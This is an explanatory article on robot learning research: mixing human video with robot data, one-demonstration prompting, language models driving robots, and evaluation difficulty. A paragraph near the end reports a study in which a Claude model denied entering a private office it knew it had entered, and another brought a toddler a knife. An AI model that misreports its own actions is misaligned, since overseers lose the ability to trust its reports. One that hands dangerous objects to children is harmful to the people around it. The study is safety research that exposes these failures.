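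Physical Intelligence found that human video helps only after a model has been trained on varied robot data. Kareer and colleagues recorded 14 hours of people doing four tasks and treated the people as another type of robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a mix of these recordings and robot data from the most similar tasks. Each test involved something that only the human recordings showed, such as a home new to the robot. Success at tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen rose from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by color rose from 57% to 78%.

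The team then repeated the experiment with models that had less robot pretraining. Models with none, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, gained nothing from the human recordings. The benefit appeared with more varied pretraining and grew when the team added data from other kinds of robot.

That seems to conflict with EgoScale and HumanScale, where human video helped without any earlier robot training. The amount of video probably explains much of the difference, since fourteen hours can show a model a new use for skills it already has, while thousands of hours can teach it much of the skill itself. Both approaches need some robot data that connects human movement to the robot's. In *EgoVerse*, Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues tested this in several laboratories on three kinds of robot, and found that human data reliably helped only when the training included matched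 human and robot recordings.

### What happens when researchers mix the sources

The broadest test of mixed data is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), from the Toyota Research Institute. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies on about 4,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 50 million pairs of images and text. They started with 523 hours from their target robot and measured what each additional source contributed. They tested the policies in 58,000 simulated runs and 2,835 real ones.

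The team selected 1,150 hours of cross-embodiment data from Open X-Embodiment, covering 12 robot setups. The data helped with new tasks, changed surroundings and spoken-style instructions. They helped most when the team trained on them first and then continued with data from the target robot alone. Open X-Embodiment was evidently more useful than Paxton's verdict on its first models suggests.

How much human video helped depended on how it was converted into training data. One method used a network to compress the changes between video frames into short codes, called latent actions, which the policy learned to predict. These codes helped when data from the target robot were scarce, but the benefit faded as the team added more. The other method used a vision-language model to describe the people's movements in words. Training on these descriptions improved performance on new tasks and with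 unfamiliar objects, even when robot data were plentiful. *EgoStudy* (2026) also found that detailed captions improve transfer from people to robots.

The weak result for latent actions does not contradict EgoScale, because Lin, Arora and colleagues did not extract precise finger movements, though they call doing so a promising next step. Their best policy combined all the useful sources and succeeded on 72.6% of runs on new simulated tasks, a 36.4% improvement over training on the target robot's data alone. None of the sources made a significant difference on tasks the robot had already trained on.

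### Levine's objection to substitutes

Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that these substitutes can supplement real robot data but cannot replace it. The title compares them to a spork, which tries to be both a spoon and a fork and is not very good as either. Simulators, human video and handheld grippers each match a robot's real situation only in part, so engineers have to design ways to connect the two. Levine expects these connections to become a bottleneck as models improve, because a stronger model is better at telling the substitute from the real thing and so transfers less from one to the other. He argues that hiding the difference from the model would only make it weaker.

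An experiment at Levine's own company counts against part of this. Kareer and colleagues, who include Levine, found that stronger pretraining made human data more useful. The model's internal representations of human and robot recordings also moved closer together. But the pretraining used real robot data, which supports Levine's view of substitutes as a supplement. Human recordings and new data from the target robot were nearly equally useful for two tasks. For clearing a table, the robot data were much better, with a score of 65% against 25%.

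A reader of Levine's essay asked how much real data a robot needs. *Phantom* proposes training on human video alone, but the large 2026 studies all used some robot data, though often a small amount compared with the human data. EgoScale needed 4 hours of matched robot recordings and up to 100 demonstrations per task, after training on more than 20,000 hours of human video.

Most of these experiments still had success rates too low for a paying customer. The main exception is Generalist's GEN-1, which was trained mostly on data from people with wearable devices. Levine is right that even such a model needs real robot data, but about an hour of it is enough for some tasks.

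## Robots that learn a task from one demonstration

Even an hour of robot data per task is a lot to ask of a user, because somebody has to record the data and retrain the model. Paxton argued in his essay *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (28 August 2026) that robots can now learn some new tasks from a single video, with no retraining. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model works from an example that the user supplies at the time, and its parameters stay fixed. The language model GPT-3 made the idea famous in 2020, because people could get it to do a new text task by typing a few examples into the prompt.

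Paxton argues that verbal instructions leave out details a robot needs. "Put away the groceries" doesn't specify where the milk goes, or that the owner likes the jars pushed to one side of the fridge. A demonstration on the same hardware shows how to move at every instant. Demonstrations also suit the way people learn, since someone with a broken dryer goes to YouTube rather than Wikipedia. So with a robot, he writes, "you must be able to prompt it with video". By a "GPT moment" he means that people without a robotics PhD or years in the industry could teach a robot to solve their own problems.

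He is right that words describe a grasp or a fold poorly, but a demonstration can be ambiguous too. A video of someone putting milk on the top shelf doesn't show whether the shelf matters or just happened to have room, and one spoken sentence would make that clear. His ideal prompt also makes his goal harder to reach, because a demonstration on the same hardware requires the robot or a matching tool, and most non-experts have only a phone.

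### How a demonstration becomes a prompt

One of Paxton's examples is Behavior Prompting Policy. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues describe it in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) and released it with its code and data. In their main experiment, a robot has to copy a drawing it has never seen.

For the real robot, the user first makes the drawing once with a handheld gripper, a version of UMI with an iPhone as its camera. Software cuts the recording into chunks, typically one per second. Each chunk holds one camera image, the gripper's position at that moment and all the movements up to the next chunk. A network compresses each chunk into a single vector, which is used like a token in a language model's prompt.

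When the robot draws, the network compares the current camera view with every chunk and gives the most weight to those that match. It gets the demonstrator's next movements from these chunks, and a diffusion component generates movements that fit the board's new position. The cycle then repeats with a new image.

To teach the network to use prompts, the team repeatedly picked one demonstration as the prompt and trained the network to predict the movements in other demonstrations of the same task. The board sat at a different angle each time, so replaying the prompt exactly would not have worked.

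In simulation, the team trained the policy on 2,000 computer-generated drawings, with five demonstrations of each, and tested it on 50 new drawings made by a person. Its lines were off by 3.43 pixels on average, an error 80.7% lower than that of a similar policy given only a picture of the finished drawing. On the real arm, with 1,000 training drawings, the reduction was 47.9%. When the team erased recent strokes partway through a simulated run, the network's attention jumped back from chunk 11 to chunk 7, and the policy continued drawing from there.

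Patel and colleagues also tested the effect of task variety, which Lin and colleagues had left out of their study of data scaling laws. For a fixed number of demonstrations, training on more drawings with fewer examples of each worked better. Error on new drawings kept falling until the training set had roughly 1,000 different drawings.

The prompt hurt performance when the training data had too little variety. The team trained a two-armed version on only three ways of folding a sweater. It succeeded in 59 of 75 attempts, while a version that received written instructions succeeded in 74. In 12 of the 16 failures, the robot performed all or part of the wrong fold, often quite competently.

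On simulated tabletop tasks with hundreds of training examples, demonstrations beat written instructions by 10.7% to 20.8%, depending on the test. However, these tasks were new combinations of familiar skills, and the prompt always showed the same objects the robot then had to handle. The experiments therefore support Paxton's view that variety matters more than repetition, but they don't show that one demonstration can teach a new skill.

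### The evidence that it scales

Paxton writes that the ability to learn a task from one demonstration has to scale before it is really useful. He cites four results from 2026, three from start-ups and one from Ant Group's robotics team, and says they have "demonstrated conclusively" that developers can scale it for general manipulation.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Introducing S1*, published that August by Skild AI, which has raised nearly $1.7 billion, according to The Robot Report. All the results for the S1 model come from the company itself. A user gives S1 one video of a person doing a task. In the company's example, staff started filming someone potting a plant at 9:16 pm, and the robot began potting one at 9:27. Skild AI says S1 can carry out tasks of up to ten minutes that were not in its training data, including cooking pancakes.

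To measure the effect of scale, the company trained policies on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. Some were prompted with a video and others with a written instruction, but they otherwise shared the same data, design and computing budget. With 1,000 hours, written instructions did better on familiar tasks, at 53% against 43%, but video prompts overtook them as the data grew. On unfamiliar tasks the difference became large. With 100,000 hours, the video-prompted policy scored 66% and the one given written instructions scored 9%.

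Skild AI then retrained the language-prompted policy on the unfamiliar tasks. It needed roughly 380 teleoperated demonstrations to match what the other policy achieved after one video. With 2,000 demonstrations it reached 86%, so retraining still works better when enough data is available.

The 66% figure is the average success rate for each step of a task, and people stepped in after failures so that the robot could attempt every step. If the steps were independent, a robot with that rate would finish a ten-step task without help less than 2% of the time. The true rate may be higher, since S1 often retries after a mistake, but Skild AI gives no figure for whole tasks.

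Generalist AI, the company behind GEN-1, reports in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* that its model averaged 59% success on ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Retraining it very briefly on five minutes of data per task raised the average to 83%. The company points out that GPT-3 averaged only about 45% on language tasks after one example. That comparison is fair as a measure of novelty, but a user can ignore a wrong answer more easily than physical damage caused by a robot's mistake.

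Paxton's other two examples are Rhoda's model, which learned from years of video and can take human video as a prompt, and Ant Group's LingBot-VA, which is openly published.

"Conclusively" is too strong. Skild AI's curve is good evidence that success on new tasks rises with data, but it comes from one company testing its own policies on its own benchmarks. GEN-1.5 shows that one very large model has the ability, but not how the ability grows. Patel and colleagues ran a more open test of the role of variety, though on much simpler tasks. Paxton's claim that scaling is *possible* is well supported, but how far scaling goes is unknown.

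Skild AI's 100,000 hours of data come to about 1/560 of the 2 trillion tokens that Paxton estimates a robot GPT needs. Useful in-context learning therefore appears long before that target, but it is not reliable at this scale.

### An ability that usually needs special training

GPT-3 could learn from examples without being trained specifically to do so. Paxton notes that developers, by contrast, often have to train robot models to act on an earlier video. Skild AI did this by specifying every training task with only a demonstration, which sometimes came from a different scene, camera angle or body. Patel and colleagues paired demonstrations for the same reason.

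GEN-1.5 is an exception. Generalist AI trained it on continuous stretches of recorded activity, not on demonstrations followed by new attempts. The company isn't sure why prompting it with a demonstration still works. One of its hypotheses is that physical work is full of repeated cycles, so a model that learns to continue them can treat a demonstration as the previous cycle. If that is right, special training may be a shortcut that very large datasets make unnecessary, but one company's model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

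General-purpose language models don't automatically have this ability either. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that one demonstration brings no overall gain when a language model controls the robot directly. The paper's own method chooses which part of a demonstration to show and when, because the model makes tens to hundreds of decisions in one attempt. A method called RoboICL gives an unmodified GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has just done, as the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *看一遍就会* (2026). RoboICL did very well on several manipulation tests, though some of that success must be due to Astra itself.

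### Language models that control robots

OpenAI released Astra six days after Paxton's essay. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm, supplied some paintbrushes, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth iteration the painting was remarkably good.

Two months earlier, such models had seemed to need a lot of help. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), several of them controlled a simulated arm directly and completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. None got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The models did much better when they supervised a VLA, but the pair usually did worse than the VLA alone. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the VLA could not do by itself.

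By November, the best models were doing far more. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. These models also learned without retraining, but from their own practice rather than a demonstration.

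GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But across all the models, only five of 90 attempts to load a dishwasher ended with the dish in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

Results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated tasks from the National University of Singapore, Claude Fable 5.2 came first with 21.67%, according to *Import AI 483* (Clark, 2026).

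Playground combines many such tests in its Robot Intelligence Index. It puts the odds of GPT-6.2 Astra outscoring π0 on the same benchmark at about 100 to 1. But on one benchmark with real robots, the top language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September holds, language models could finish nine in ten in a year, at 3 minutes and $12 each, though three months is a short period to project from.

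A robot that is competent at a task may still act unsafely. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when only describing what they would do, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The team designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not rates to expect in a home, but the results show that good answers in text are weak evidence of safe behavior in a robot.

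These models don't yet show that robot data was never the bottleneck, because outsiders don't know how much robot data went into them. Astra's pretraining included some, according to Vedder, and Playground believes, on indirect evidence, that laboratories now fine-tune their models for robots. Among 21 language models, skill at controlling robots mostly rises with skill at coding, but GPT-6.2 Astra sits 382 points above that trend, so its odds of beating a rival are about nine times what the trend predicts. Coding skill alone doesn't explain that gap, and robot training is a plausible cause.

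The results weaken the idea that a robot must learn everything from recordings of robots. It can get much of what it needs to interpret a scene, plan and correct itself from other sources. Speed, cost and jobs like laundry are still open problems, and data from real robots may matter most there. Berman and colleagues suggest that language models could themselves produce such data, but they cost $115 for each success on a hard task, and a person with a teleoperation rig is almost certainly cheaper.

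### Why scaling claims are hard to check

In *Robotics Evaluation Is Changing Fast*, published on 4 December, Paxton (2026) writes that robotics is progressing very quickly but that it is hard to tell what works. He quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna, who told a recent workshop that "evaluation is the bottleneck", because it takes so long to get a clear signal once models do fairly well.

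A sample-size calculation supports Ma's point. Suppose a laboratory wants to confirm that a new policy fails half as often as an old one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 55 trials of each policy if the old one fails half the time, but about 2,300 of each if the old one fails 2% of the time. At one minute per trial, 2,300 trials take about 38 hours of robot time per policy.

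Measuring a scaling law takes much more work than testing a single policy, because each point on the curve is a separate policy that needs its own trials. Lin and colleagues ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, mostly for two tasks. A comparable study of a general robot model would have to cover hundreds of tasks, and its most important points would be those near 100% success, where comparing policies takes longest.

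Prediction error on recorded data is quicker to measure, but Paxton explains in *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* that it can't replace these trials. Small errors in predicted actions accumulate and change the outcome unless the policy is good enough to recover from them. A fixed recording can't show whether it would recover, so researchers have to use an interactive simulation or find a way to compare methods on real hardware.

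Sharing policy evaluation among laboratories reduces the work for each one but creates new problems. RoboArena, a public leaderboard, relies on volunteers who compare pairs of policies on real robots. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, Paxton reports that some teams signed up as evaluators and then often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, which he treats as benchmark hacking. RoboArena now marks models whose scores are based on too few comparisons, and one of the models competing for first place had that mark when he wrote.
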